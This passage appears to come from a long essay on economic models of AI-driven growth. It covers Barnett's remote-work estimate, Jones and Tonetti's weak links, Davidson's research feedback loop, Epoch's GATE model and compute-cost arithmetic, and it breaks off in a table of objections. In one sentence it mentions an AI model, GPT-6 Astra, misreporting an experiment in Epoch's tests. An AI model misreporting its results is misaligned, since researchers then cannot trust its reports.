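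Barnett's critic built a small model with two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers, to show how much this could matter. Remote work makes up three-quarters of the accountants' costs and a quarter of the bricklayers'. Neither firm can substitute much between remote and other work, with an elasticity of only 0.01. But customers switch very easily between accounting and bricklaying, with an elasticity of 44. For the economy as a whole, σ starts at about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic scenario.

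When AI makes remote work cheap, accounting becomes much cheaper than bricklaying. Customers switch to accounting, and in-person workers leave building sites to work for accountants. This switch produces the high σ, but it can only happen once. When nearly everyone works in accounting, the only way to use more remote work is to replace in-person work inside accounting firms, which is almost impossible, so the overall σ falls from 10 towards 0.01.

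Output stops at about 2.3 times its starting level, however many AI workers there are. Accounting starts as 34% of the economy, and a quarter of its costs, or 8.5% of all costs, is in-person work. Bricklaying is the other 66%, and three-quarters of its costs, or 49.5% of all costs, is in-person work. In-person work therefore makes up 58% of all costs. If all of this work moved to accounting, accounting could grow to 6.8 times its original size (58 / 8.5). That is about 2.3 times the original size of the whole economy (6.8 × 34%).

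With these settings, remote work makes up 42% of initial costs, although the critic meant to match Barnett's 34%. Correcting the share while keeping the initial σ at 10 moves the limit only to about 2.6, so the argument still holds.

The model unrealistically assumes that a tax return is a good replacement for a wall, but it is meant as a counterexample, not a forecast. It shows that a σ of 10 today is compatible with output rising 300-fold or levelling off at just above double. In another version, where in-person work makes up only 1% of accounting firms' costs, output rises about 50-fold before it reaches its limit, even though firms are just as inflexible as before.

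So a lot depends on how much in-person work remains inside industries that look mostly remote. Barnett's labelling of tasks is some evidence for his critic's view. If 34% of tasks are remote but the top five tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations, most remote work probably happens alongside work that requires someone to be there. Firms could separate the two by reorganising jobs, as they did when they moved call centres away from their branches, but they may not be able to reduce the in-person part to 1%.

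σ could also rise. *GATE* (2025), a larger model of the economics of AI automation, also uses a single fixed number to represent how well AI and human labour work together. In a review of that model, Golub considers this a significant limitation because the relationship is likely to change as AI improves. His example is AI that at first makes experienced staff more valuable by doing routine tasks, but later can supervise or replace them. A similar change could make in-person work less of a bottleneck, for instance if AI guided an untrained worker through a repair that now needs a specialist. Golub's point weakens confidence in any constant σ, including a low one.

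### Whether displaced workers would move

If in-person work is the bottleneck, output depends heavily on how many people do it. At σ = 0.5, output reaches 1.5 times today's level if no displaced workers move into in-person work, 1.9 times if half do, and 2.3 times if all do. Moving these workers raises output more than another hundredfold increase in the number of AI workers would.

Barnett's figure of half is an assumption not based on data. It means that about one in six American workers would move from a desk job to a field such as care, construction or maintenance. Higher pay should attract them. If wages reflect what each worker adds to output, the CES formula implies that in-person wages would rise to about 2.3 times today's level at σ = 0.5. But a 55-year-old lawyer might be unable to work as a roofer at any wage, and some in-person occupations require years of training.

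*GATE* makes the most favourable assumption about this, that all human labour can move at once to whatever tasks AI can't yet do. It acknowledges that this weakens the bottlenecks and so may make its estimate of AI's economic impact too high.

Korinek and colleagues model the movement as a job search that takes time and is harder for people who change occupation. They divide the workforce into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. The model may still understate how hard the move is for workers, since a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the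 same as everyone else there.

This suggests that the speed of automation affects how much the economy gains from it. If AI took over remote work over thirty years, much of the movement could happen through retirement and young people choosing different careers. If it took three years, output might stay closer to 1.5 times today's level than 1.9 for some time, with many people out of work.

### What is left of the estimate

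In response to his critic, Barnett corrected an error in how he had set the starting values for his graphs and added the movement of displaced workers, which the earlier version had not varied. He kept the assumption that σ stays constant and still considered the optimistic scenario more likely.

The conservative end of his range holds up fairly well. If σ is 0.5 and half of the displaced workers move, output nearly doubles. The gain would be larger using the wage-based share of 46% for remote work. A σ of 0.25 would cut the gain to about 44%, still many times Acemoglu's estimate, though Acemoglu does not assume that AI can do every remote task.

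The case for a tenfold rise is much weaker. It requires σ to stay at about 1 or higher while remote work grows a thousandfold, which neither evidence from the pandemic nor estimates for skilled and unskilled labour can show. A tenfold rise remains possible, particularly if firms find ways to redesign in-person work, but Barnett's evidence does not show that it is the most likely result of automating remote work alone.

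### Why this is a level effect

Both of Barnett's scenarios compare the economy before and after AI takes over remote work, so they don't imply that fast growth would continue. Once AI was doing the remote tasks and the displaced workers had settled into new jobs, growth would return to whatever rate other causes could sustain.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast has this shape on a much smaller scale. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP, close to Barnett's share. Yet he expects it to raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth is strongest in the early 2030s and then fades to less than 0.04 percentage points.

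A level effect can still produce very fast growth while it lasts. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US growth reaches 15% a year in 2030, although σ is only 0.5 and AI has raised the stock of ideas by just 0.6%. Nearly all of that growth comes from AI quickly taking over existing tasks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* likewise finds that rapid automation, over less than a decade or so, could cause a short surge of explosive growth even if substantial bottlenecks remain.

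If σ were 10, growth could last longer, because output would keep rising almost in proportion to the number of AI workers. But that number would have to keep doubling, and each doubling would require more chips, power stations and data centres. Building those is largely in-person work, which people still do in this scenario unless robots take it over.

Technology, the A in the formula, could also keep growth high. Barnett holds it constant and says this makes even his optimistic scenario conservative in one respect, because AI that does remote work would also do a good deal of scientific research.

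## Jones and Tonetti's weak links, and whether automated research overcomes them

Much of the work that improves technology can be done remotely. Researchers read, calculate, write code, design experiments and write up results, and remote-capable AI could do all of that even if people still had to run the laboratory. Gains in research also spread further than gains in most other work, because every hospital can use a new drug formula at the same time, while an extra accountant helps only her own clients. Faster research could raise output even in jobs that AI cannot do, by giving nurses better drugs and builders better materials.

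Automated research might also turn Barnett's one-time gain into a lasting acceleration, because some of the extra output could pay for more research. That depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of research and production still needs people.

### How growth can feed on itself

Economists describe research with an idea-production equation:

New ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

- R is research effort and Q is the stock of existing ideas.
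- λ (lambda) measures how well effort adds up. If it is 1, twice the effort finds twice as many ideas. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A negative value means that ideas get harder to find.
- q is a constant.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on earlier research. The growth rate of ideas is then q × R ÷ Q³. If the stock of ideas doubled, it would take eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. A 1% rise in the stock would take about 3% more research.

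When people do the research, effort can't grow much faster than the number of researchers for long. If that number rises 1% a year, ideas end up growing by only a third of a percent. Machines remove this limit, because a richer economy can buy more of them. The loop then works like this:

1. Research raises the stock of ideas by 1%.
2. The new ideas raise output, and some of the extra output buys more machines, which raise it further.
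3. If society spends a fixed share of output on research, research effort rises by the same percentage as output.
4. Effort has to rise by 3% to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If output has risen by more than 3%, ideas grow faster in the next round, and growth accelerates. If it has risen by less, each round is weaker than the last.

Runaway growth therefore occurs when a 1% rise in ideas raises output by more than 3%. Jones and Tonetti divide the first of these effects by the second and call the result Φ, which I will call the feedback ratio.

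If 1% more ideas raised output by 6%, for example, the ratio would be 2. Growth eventually accelerates without limit when the ratio is above 1.

### Automating production and automating research

AI that can do any remote job would take over most of research but only part of production. The distinction matters because *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of the theory, reaches a firmer conclusion about production than about research.

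If machines can do all the work of production, they can also build more machines. Their number then compounds, and output grows rapidly even if nobody invents anything. If research also lets each machine build more machines per year, the growth rate keeps rising, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. It could speed up growth if huge numbers of AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but growth could stay bounded if some part of the research process is hard to speed up. AI that can do any remote job is closer to this case, since people would still have to build the chip factories and power stations.

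Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources would stop the growth from full automation any time soon. Resources earn less than 5% of income today. In their model, when capital earns a third of income, the economy grows about 1.5 times as fast as technology improves. If resources earned 5% and machines did everything else, it would grow 20 times as fast, so technological progress of 1% a year would mean growth of 20%.

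They also give a reason to doubt that human bottlenecks would last forever. If someone can build a machine to do a task at some price, rising wages will eventually make the machine worth buying. The exceptions are jobs where customers specifically want a person, such as childcare, sport or religious services, and perhaps the oversight of AI. But this argument doesn't establish when a bottleneck would end, and one that lasted fifty years would matter a great deal for a twenty-year forecast.

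### What automation has done for growth so far

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They found that full automation could make growth explode, but that bottlenecks could prevent the explosion. But they assumed a pace of automation and held the productivity of machines at each task constant. Jones and Tonetti try to measure both from US history.

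No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

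Switching from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A farmer buys a combine harvester when it becomes as cheap as hiring people with scythes, so at first he saves almost nothing. He gains later because harvesters, unlike people with scythes, keep improving.

Jones and Tonetti put this into a simple equation. Productivity growth equals a baseline, from better workers and everything else, plus capital's share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business since 1950, the numbers are roughly:

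1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had been unable to automate any more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, even with machines improving at the same rate on the tasks they already did.

This result relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the growth lost. In their January draft, they called ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The task lists also include only work that existed in 1950, so they hardly cover a job like managing a company's cybersecurity and may overstate how much of today's work machines do.

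### Why the slow tasks come to dominate costs

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. They set σ between tasks at 0.3, well below Barnett's pessimistic 0.5.

With σ this low, the tasks that improve fastest soon account for very little of total spending. Suppose machines and people each account for half of all costs. If the machines' tasks become ten times cheaper relative to the people's, the machines' share of costs falls to 17%, and if they become a hundred times cheaper, it falls to 4%. If machines keep improving by 4.1% a year and people by 0.5%, average productivity growth drops from 2.3% to 0.6% as the machines' share falls from half to 4%.

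Jones and Tonetti see this pattern in computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income attributed to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%.

Automation counters this by moving more tasks from people to machines. Growth accelerates only if that happens fast enough to offset the shrinking share of the tasks already automated.

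Jones and Tonetti also calculate that output would rise by just 18% if AI did all remote work with infinite productivity, assuming that this work accounts for a third of GDP. The formula is the same as for Barnett's ceiling, but with a lower σ. In their January draft, which used a σ of 0.5, the gain was 50%. Even if machines did 95% of all work with infinite productivity, output would reach only about 3.6 times its original level at a σ of 0.3, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the other 5%.

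A value of 0.3 is defensible, but Jones and Tonetti have not measured it directly. They base it on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour, which they treat as an upper limit on σ between tasks. They cited a survey of these estimates to support 0.5 in January and the same survey to support 0.3 in March. Other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

### The growth path, with dates

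To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti combine the task model with the idea-production equation. Ideas improve machines a lot and people a little, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The feedback ratio is:

Φ = λ ÷ (1 − φ) × [θ_L + θ_K × s ÷ (1 − s)]

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improves people and machines, respectively, and s is capital's long-run share of income. The term s ÷ (1 − s) accounts for the extra machines bought with extra output.

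They run the model in two ways. One assumes that AI continues the pattern of automation in US private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past | Whole economy improves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
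| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Feedback ratio (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Annual growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual outcome if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Steady growth of 19% a year | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. In the second case, this matters much sooner, because the explosion doesn't happen if people keep some tasks forever.

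Infinite income is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the acceleration. The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, which the US economy has not sustained. So it is better to read the result as an explosion about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers, whenever that might be.

The long-run outcome in the first case is sensitive to small changes in the parameters. With those in the March draft, raising capital's long-run share of income from 36% to 38% is enough to push the feedback ratio above 1, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. In the January draft the ratio was 1.40, so growth did eventually explode, though a simplified calculation put the explosion 178 years away. Yet the two drafts give similar forecasts for the next few decades. Output in 2060 is 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above in the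 March draft. The model is much better at showing that a continuation of past automation would be slow than at showing where it would end.

The January draft also includes an experiment that is more relevant to AI that can do remote jobs. Jones and Tonetti supposed that AI gave research productivity a one-time, permanent increase of 25%, on top of the automation already in the model. Output per person after 20 years was then 22% above trend instead of 4%. This fairly modest boost to research added about one percentage point to annual growth, and AI that could do every researcher's desk work might boost research much more.

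### Davidson's reply

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of human and machine work as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research only as fast as they take over everything else, including nursing and plumbing. AI that can do any remote job would instead automate most of software research while people still did nearly all the plumbing.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by dividing research into separate fields, where advances in one speed up progress in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. The paper combines this technological feedback with economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome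 diminishing returns to ideas.

Links between fields can sustain an acceleration that no single field could sustain alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% advance in software leads to a further 0.7% advance in software and a 0.4% advance in chips, while a 1% advance in chips leads to a further 0.7% advance in chips and a 0.4% advance in software. Progress in software alone would fade, since each round would be only 70% as large as the one before. But a 1% advance in both fields would lead to a further 1.1% advance in both, then 1.21%, and so on.

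Davidson and colleagues run a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

They describe the simulation behind the six-year figure as simple, and its calibration to recent AI progress may not hold for other fields. AI developers have had rapidly growing supplies of computing power, whereas a drug researcher may have to wait years for the results of a trial. If automation in other sectors never exceeds 5%, the tasks people still do would also limit how much better software could increase the output of goods. Jones and Tonetti estimate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about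 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3.

That estimate treats software as a product that makes up 2% of the economy. It would be too low for AI software that could go on to do other people's jobs. The gain would then depend on how many jobs the software takes over and how quickly, which is the condition that Davidson and colleagues attach to their own result. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) also contrasts the two papers in this way. The disagreement is more about how long bottlenecks would last than about whether they exist.

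### Bottlenecks inside research

Research has weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Remote-capable AI would by definition make these decisions as well as a competent researcher, but until AI reaches that standard, the need for human decisions could limit how much it speeds up research.

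Checking results could become another weak link, as GPT-6 Astra's misreported experiment in Epoch's tests suggests. If choosing experiments and checking results take up a tenth of a researcher's time, and AI does the rest instantly, the researcher can complete at most ten times as many projects. By the idea-production equation, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would eventually raise the stock of ideas to about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. That gain could be very valuable, but ideas would then grow at their old rate unless higher output kept paying for more research.

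Some evidence from drug development suggests that expert checking matters. According to studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review, AI speeds up discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and it helps most at firms whose staff know the field well enough to filter out false positives.

Evidence from science as a whole is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research by Hao and co-authors on papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, and that AI adoption narrowed the range of topics by 4.6%. Three times as many papers doesn't mean three times as many useful ideas, and productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. But AI can evidently draw scientists into neglected areas as well as crowded ones. After AlphaFold2 (an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins) appeared, basic research on proteins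 whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures.

Bazzichi and colleagues also describe how automated research could weaken itself even without a human bottleneck. In their model, a firm profits from a discovery until a rival overtakes it. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may at first attempt more radical ideas, because AI makes distant fields easier to combine. But discoveries also come faster, so each one stays profitable for less time, and beyond some point firms may prefer small, safe improvements. Knowledge could still grow faster because there would be more of these improvements, but in some simulations its growth rises and then falls. The effect is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that a thousand times as many AI researchers would produce the same kinds of ideas as people do.

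None of this directly measures whether AI is speeding up AI research, the loop that matters most in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Epoch's tests come closer. They suggest that an AI developer could get a lot of help from the best models of October 2026 but would still need its researchers to turn ideas into runnable experiments. Showing that the loop was strong enough to sustain itself would require evidence that AI progress was accelerating by more than growth in computing power and research staff could explain.

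### How fast the remaining tasks would go

Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula that connects the feedback ratio to the pace of automation:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ 3%

The 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, the 3% is the economy's initial growth rate, and x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The ratio reaches 1 when x is 1.75% if σ is 0.3, 1.25% if σ is 0.5, and 2.25% if σ is 0.1. Quite large disagreements about σ therefore move the threshold by only about half a percentage point either way.

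Plausible values of x vary much more. The historical average is 1.7%, very close to the threshold, or half that if ChatGPT overstated past automation by a factor of two. If AI took ten years to take over the 34% of tasks that Barnett counts as remote, x would average about 4.2%, slightly above the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. If it took five years, x would average 8.3%, and if it took 25 years, x would equal the historical average.

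The most important disputed parameter is therefore the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Jones. The blogger reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, up from the March draft. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, predicting that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

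But a fast decade would not be enough by itself. The formula assumes that automation continues at the same pace until almost nothing is left for people to do, but remote-capable AI would run out of remote tasks. After that, x would depend on how quickly machines took over in-person work. If that took many decades, the economy would get the level effect of automating remote work and some extra growth from faster research, followed by a long wait for the remaining work to be automated. AI could shorten the wait by designing better robots, but people would still have to build the first factories to make them.

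## The GATE model: computing power, investment and the number of AI workers

How quickly AI could take over remote tasks depends partly on how fast companies can build the chips to train and run it. Jones and Tonetti based the pace of automation on history. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, instead calculates it from spending on chips and AI research, then calculates how automation affects growth and further spending. In its standard run, the world economy is growing 23% a year by 2027. Epoch doesn't expect that, but the wider case for explosive growth relies on much of the same reasoning.

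### Two uses for computing power

Forecasts of this kind rely on "scaling", which means using more computing power both to train AI and to run it. Developers pay for training once, and more training produces a model that can do more tasks. They pay to run each copy for as long as it works, because it takes up computing power. AI needs both kinds of computing power to add much to world output. An AI that could do every remote job would add little if there were only enough chips for a million copies, and a 2023 chatbot would replace few accountants even with a billion copies running.

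The evidence for the training half comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, and the paper on *GATE* cites estimates that this requirement halves every 8 to 16 months. GATE therefore uses "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. But scaling laws predict scores on narrow technical measures, so the link between effective compute and the share of jobs that AI can do is an assumption.

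### From investment to output

The first part of the model turns money into effective compute:

C = Q × S

- C is effective compute.
- Q is the number of operations the world's chips can perform in a year.
- S is how many effective operations each real one is worth. It starts at 1 in 2025 and rises as algorithms improve.

Society can raise C by buying chips, designing better chips or finding better algorithms. A better algorithm speeds up every chip already in use, whereas a better design improves only new chips. Research has diminishing returns, as in the idea-production equation. With the standard settings, chip research spending must rise by about 46% each time chip efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Progress also slows as chips approach a physical limit, which GATE sets at 100,000 times their 2025 efficiency.

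Adding chips quickly is expensive because a new chip factory takes around two years to build and its suppliers also need time to grow. In GATE, the cost of adding chips therefore rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. About 30% of the stock of chips also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

The second part turns effective compute into automation:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [1 − log₁₀(T ÷ C_T) ÷ Δ]

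- f is the share of tasks AI can do, and f₀ is the share at the start.
- C_T is the effective compute that has gone into the largest training run, with an allowance for letting the model think longer.
- T is the amount at which AI can do every task.
- Δ is the number of tenfold increases in training between the point where AI starts to automate new tasks and T.

If f₀ is close to zero and Δ is 10, each tenfold increase in training automates another tenth of all tasks. If Δ is 5, it automates another fifth. The formula applies only between those two points. Below the first, the share of tasks automated stays at f₀, and above T it stays at 100%.

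The number of AI workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. A model can do some tasks slightly beyond its training by running for longer, but a task that calls for ten times as much training as the model has had would take 10 to 100 times the usual computing power to run.

The third part turns the work of people and AI into output:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

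Here W is the combined work of people and AI, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is technology. GATE combines tasks into W with the same CES formula that Barnett used, with σ at about 0.6. It holds A constant, so it leaves out the effect of AI research on the rest of technology, which was Jones and Tonetti's main subject.

An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Higher output pays for more chips, which automate more tasks and raise output again.

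### A run with the standard settings

The standard run begins in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of physical capital. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner immediately invests about $25 trillion in AI, 24% of world output. By 2027 the economy is growing 23% a year. Growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated between 50% and 70%.

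This seems surprising for a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. But suppose AI can do the automated tasks in unlimited quantities, all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and society builds enough ordinary capital to match. Output can then reach (share of tasks left)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ)) times its starting level:

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output, σ = 0.6 (GATE) | Maximum output, σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) |
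|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times the starting level | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 6 times | 2.7 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 5.6 times |
| 90% | about 350 times | 27 times |

Reaching 2.5 times the starting level in five years requires 20% growth a year. So the early surge in GATE can be a level effect, like Barnett's, compressed into a few years. The gains grow much larger towards the end because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

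Remote work makes up 34% of tasks or 46% of wages, so AI that could do any remote job would bring the economy to roughly the stage where GATE's growth passes 20%. But the run is not a forecast for that case, because the planner spends $25 trillion in the first year expecting AI to eventually do all work, including nursing and plumbing. When Epoch announced GATE, it acknowledged that the model wrongly lets software replace people in physical jobs without robots. Investors who expected automation to stop at remote work would have much less reason to spend so heavily.

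### Less favourable assumptions

Potlogea and Ho call growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and try three changes to slow growth in the model. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. In the second, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. In the third, displaced workers never move to other tasks. Epoch AI considers both this last assumption and the standard one, that everyone moves immediately, unrealistic.

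With all three changes, the world economy grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. At 12%, the whole world would be growing as fast as the East Asian economies did in their fastest years of the twentieth century.

This is probably the most relevant GATE result for remote-capable AI, since 40% is close to the remote share of work. But it is still too favourable, because automation always reaches 100% in the end. Investors doubt this only until AI passes 30%, after which they know full automation is coming and invest accordingly. Neither the standard run nor the modified one covers the case where AI does all remote work and automation then stops.

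GATE's technical limitations are another reason for caution. In an article for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that GATE has more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method, and add-ons that can make the simulation especially unstable. The less favourable run depends on those add-ons, but the standard run does not use them. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists. It also says that GATE's outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts.

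### The main criticisms and Epoch's replies

The most basic criticism of GATE is that it assumes enough training will achieve full automation. Users can change T, the amount of training needed, but they can't choose a world in which no amount is enough. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE sets T by the "bio anchors" method, which starts from estimates of the human brain's computing power rather than from evidence about jobs.

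Epoch defends this approach partly by its record. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the brain that handles vision. At the rate computers were then improving, they would catch up around 2016, about when computer vision became impressive. That is a striking success, but it concerns only one ability, for which there was plenty of training data. GATE leaves out data, and Epoch accepts that this could make the model's timelines too short, especially for tasks that an AI can learn only through physical experience.

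A second objection, from Golub, is that GATE fixes σ at one number for all time. Epoch agrees that the real relationship would be more complex and would change, but replies that much lower values of σ usually still allow a large acceleration. However, Epoch's value of 0.6 may be too high. It comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on σ between tasks. At their value of 0.3, automating half of all tasks raises output to at most 2.7 times its starting level, compared with 6 times at 0.6.

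The third objection is to the planner, which is assumed to know exactly how much automation each dollar will buy, plan 80 years ahead, and invest for the whole world. Real AI companies compete, and none of them would collect all the benefits. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the hosts reacted to the 23% figure with disbelief.

Potlogea and Ho respond that imperfect foresight matters less than one might think. When they reduce the benefits developers capture, initial investment barely changes. When they also add uncertainty, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. When Epoch released GATE, it said that 10% of world output would be about 50 times the investment in computing at the time. Companies have raised their spending a lot since then, but it is still a small fraction of what the planner chooses, even in the 15% case.

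The two authors take this gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years could justify an enormous investment. They also suggest reasons investors might hold back, such as fear of regulation or taxes and uncertainty about the cost of robots. They concede that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see.

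That last explanation seems at least as likely as underinvestment. The $50 trillion is only at stake if AI can do all work, which is what many investors doubt. If it can do only remote work, less than half of that sum is at stake, and competition would pass much of the gain on to customers. (The same investment could also end in a financial crash, a possibility that GATE does not model.)

Potlogea and Ho also note that GATE has critics on both sides. Some AI researchers think it is too cautious because it omits technological progress outside AI and can't represent software improving itself rapidly while the wider economy grows little. Criticism from both sides is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction, but opposite errors cancel out only if they are about the same size, which nobody has shown.

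### Why AI workers could multiply faster than people

The argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on GATE's details. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a simpler version of it in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Both also worked on GATE, so the two arguments are not independent. Human populations rarely grow by more than about 3% a year, but the number of AI workers could compound, like the machines in Trammell and Korinek's review, because extra output would pay for more of them.

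Their simplest calculation has no technological progress. Output comes from workers and capital, AI can do everything that people do, and society invests a fixed share of output in both chips and other capital. The long-run growth rate is then:

growth = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7 − depreciation

Here s is the share of output invested, and c is the dollar cost of the hardware needed to replace one worker. The review's best guess is that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which makes c about $15,000 at the chip prices of the time. If depreciation is negligible, investing 20% of output is enough for growth of 30% a year, and many Western countries have saved that share.

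However, the result is sensitive to both the cost and the depreciation. GATE assumes about half as much computing per dollar, which doubles the cost to $30,000, and it has chips losing 30% of their value a year and other capital 6.5%. Putting those figures into the review's formula gives:

| Cost of one AI worker | Investment needed for 30% growth, no depreciation | With GATE's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
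| $7,500 | 12% of output | 22% |
| $15,000 | 20% | 35% |
| $30,000 | 32% | 57% |

The world saves about 27% of its output, so at $30,000 per worker, saving would fall short even without depreciation. But the review estimates that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After five years at that rate, the cost per worker would be $7,500, and ordinary saving would be enough. The argument therefore becomes stronger the later human-level AI arrives.

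It could still fail if the brain estimate is too low. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, near the top of the range the review considers, an AI worker would have cost $150,000, and society would have had to invest all its output. The calculation also leaves out robots and the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause. If AI could do only remote jobs, in-person work would limit growth long before the number of AI workers did.

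### How many AI workers the chips could run

By Erdil's later figures, Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Dividing this by the computing power each worker needs gives the number that could run at once:

| Operations per second for one worker | Source of the estimate | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10¹³ | Barnett's ten billion workers on 250 million H100s | 160 million |
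| 10¹⁵ | The review's best guess for the brain | 4 million |
| 10¹⁶ | A high estimate for the brain | 400,000 |

The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. How much thinking a task requires matters just as much. If the task is beyond the model's training and needs 100 times as much computing power to run, hardware that could support 4 million AI workers supports only 40,000. The review suggests that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers, but this includes many chips that Erdil's figure leaves out.

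A chip can also run 168 hours a week, whereas a full-time employee works about 40, but the review assumes that data centres use only 40% of a chip's capacity. Together these adjustments raise the middle estimate from 4 million to about 7 million full-time workers, roughly a ninth of the 60 million Americans who could do their jobs from home.

Replacing all 60 million would take about 36 million H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw about 25 gigawatts, the output of about 25 large nuclear reactors. The chip stock has grown since 2024, and newer chips do more work per watt, so the project would be large but possible. Replacing remote workers worldwide would take several times as much computing power, and the thousandfold increase in Barnett's optimistic scenario would take far more than that.

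Evidence from 2026 suggests that cost is still an obstacle. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects in July, with a budget of up to $150 for each. Suppose a client tries the AI first and pays a freelancer the median price of $200 whenever it fails. The AI saves money only if the average attempt costs less than $32 (15.8% of $200). At the 41.3% success rate that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 in November, the limit rises to $83. Neither limit includes the cost of the client's time checking the work. A higher success rate can therefore lower the price of a completed project as much as cheaper chips can.

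### The objections and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI able to do most or all human work might not cause explosive growth, and estimate the chance that each would prevent it:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
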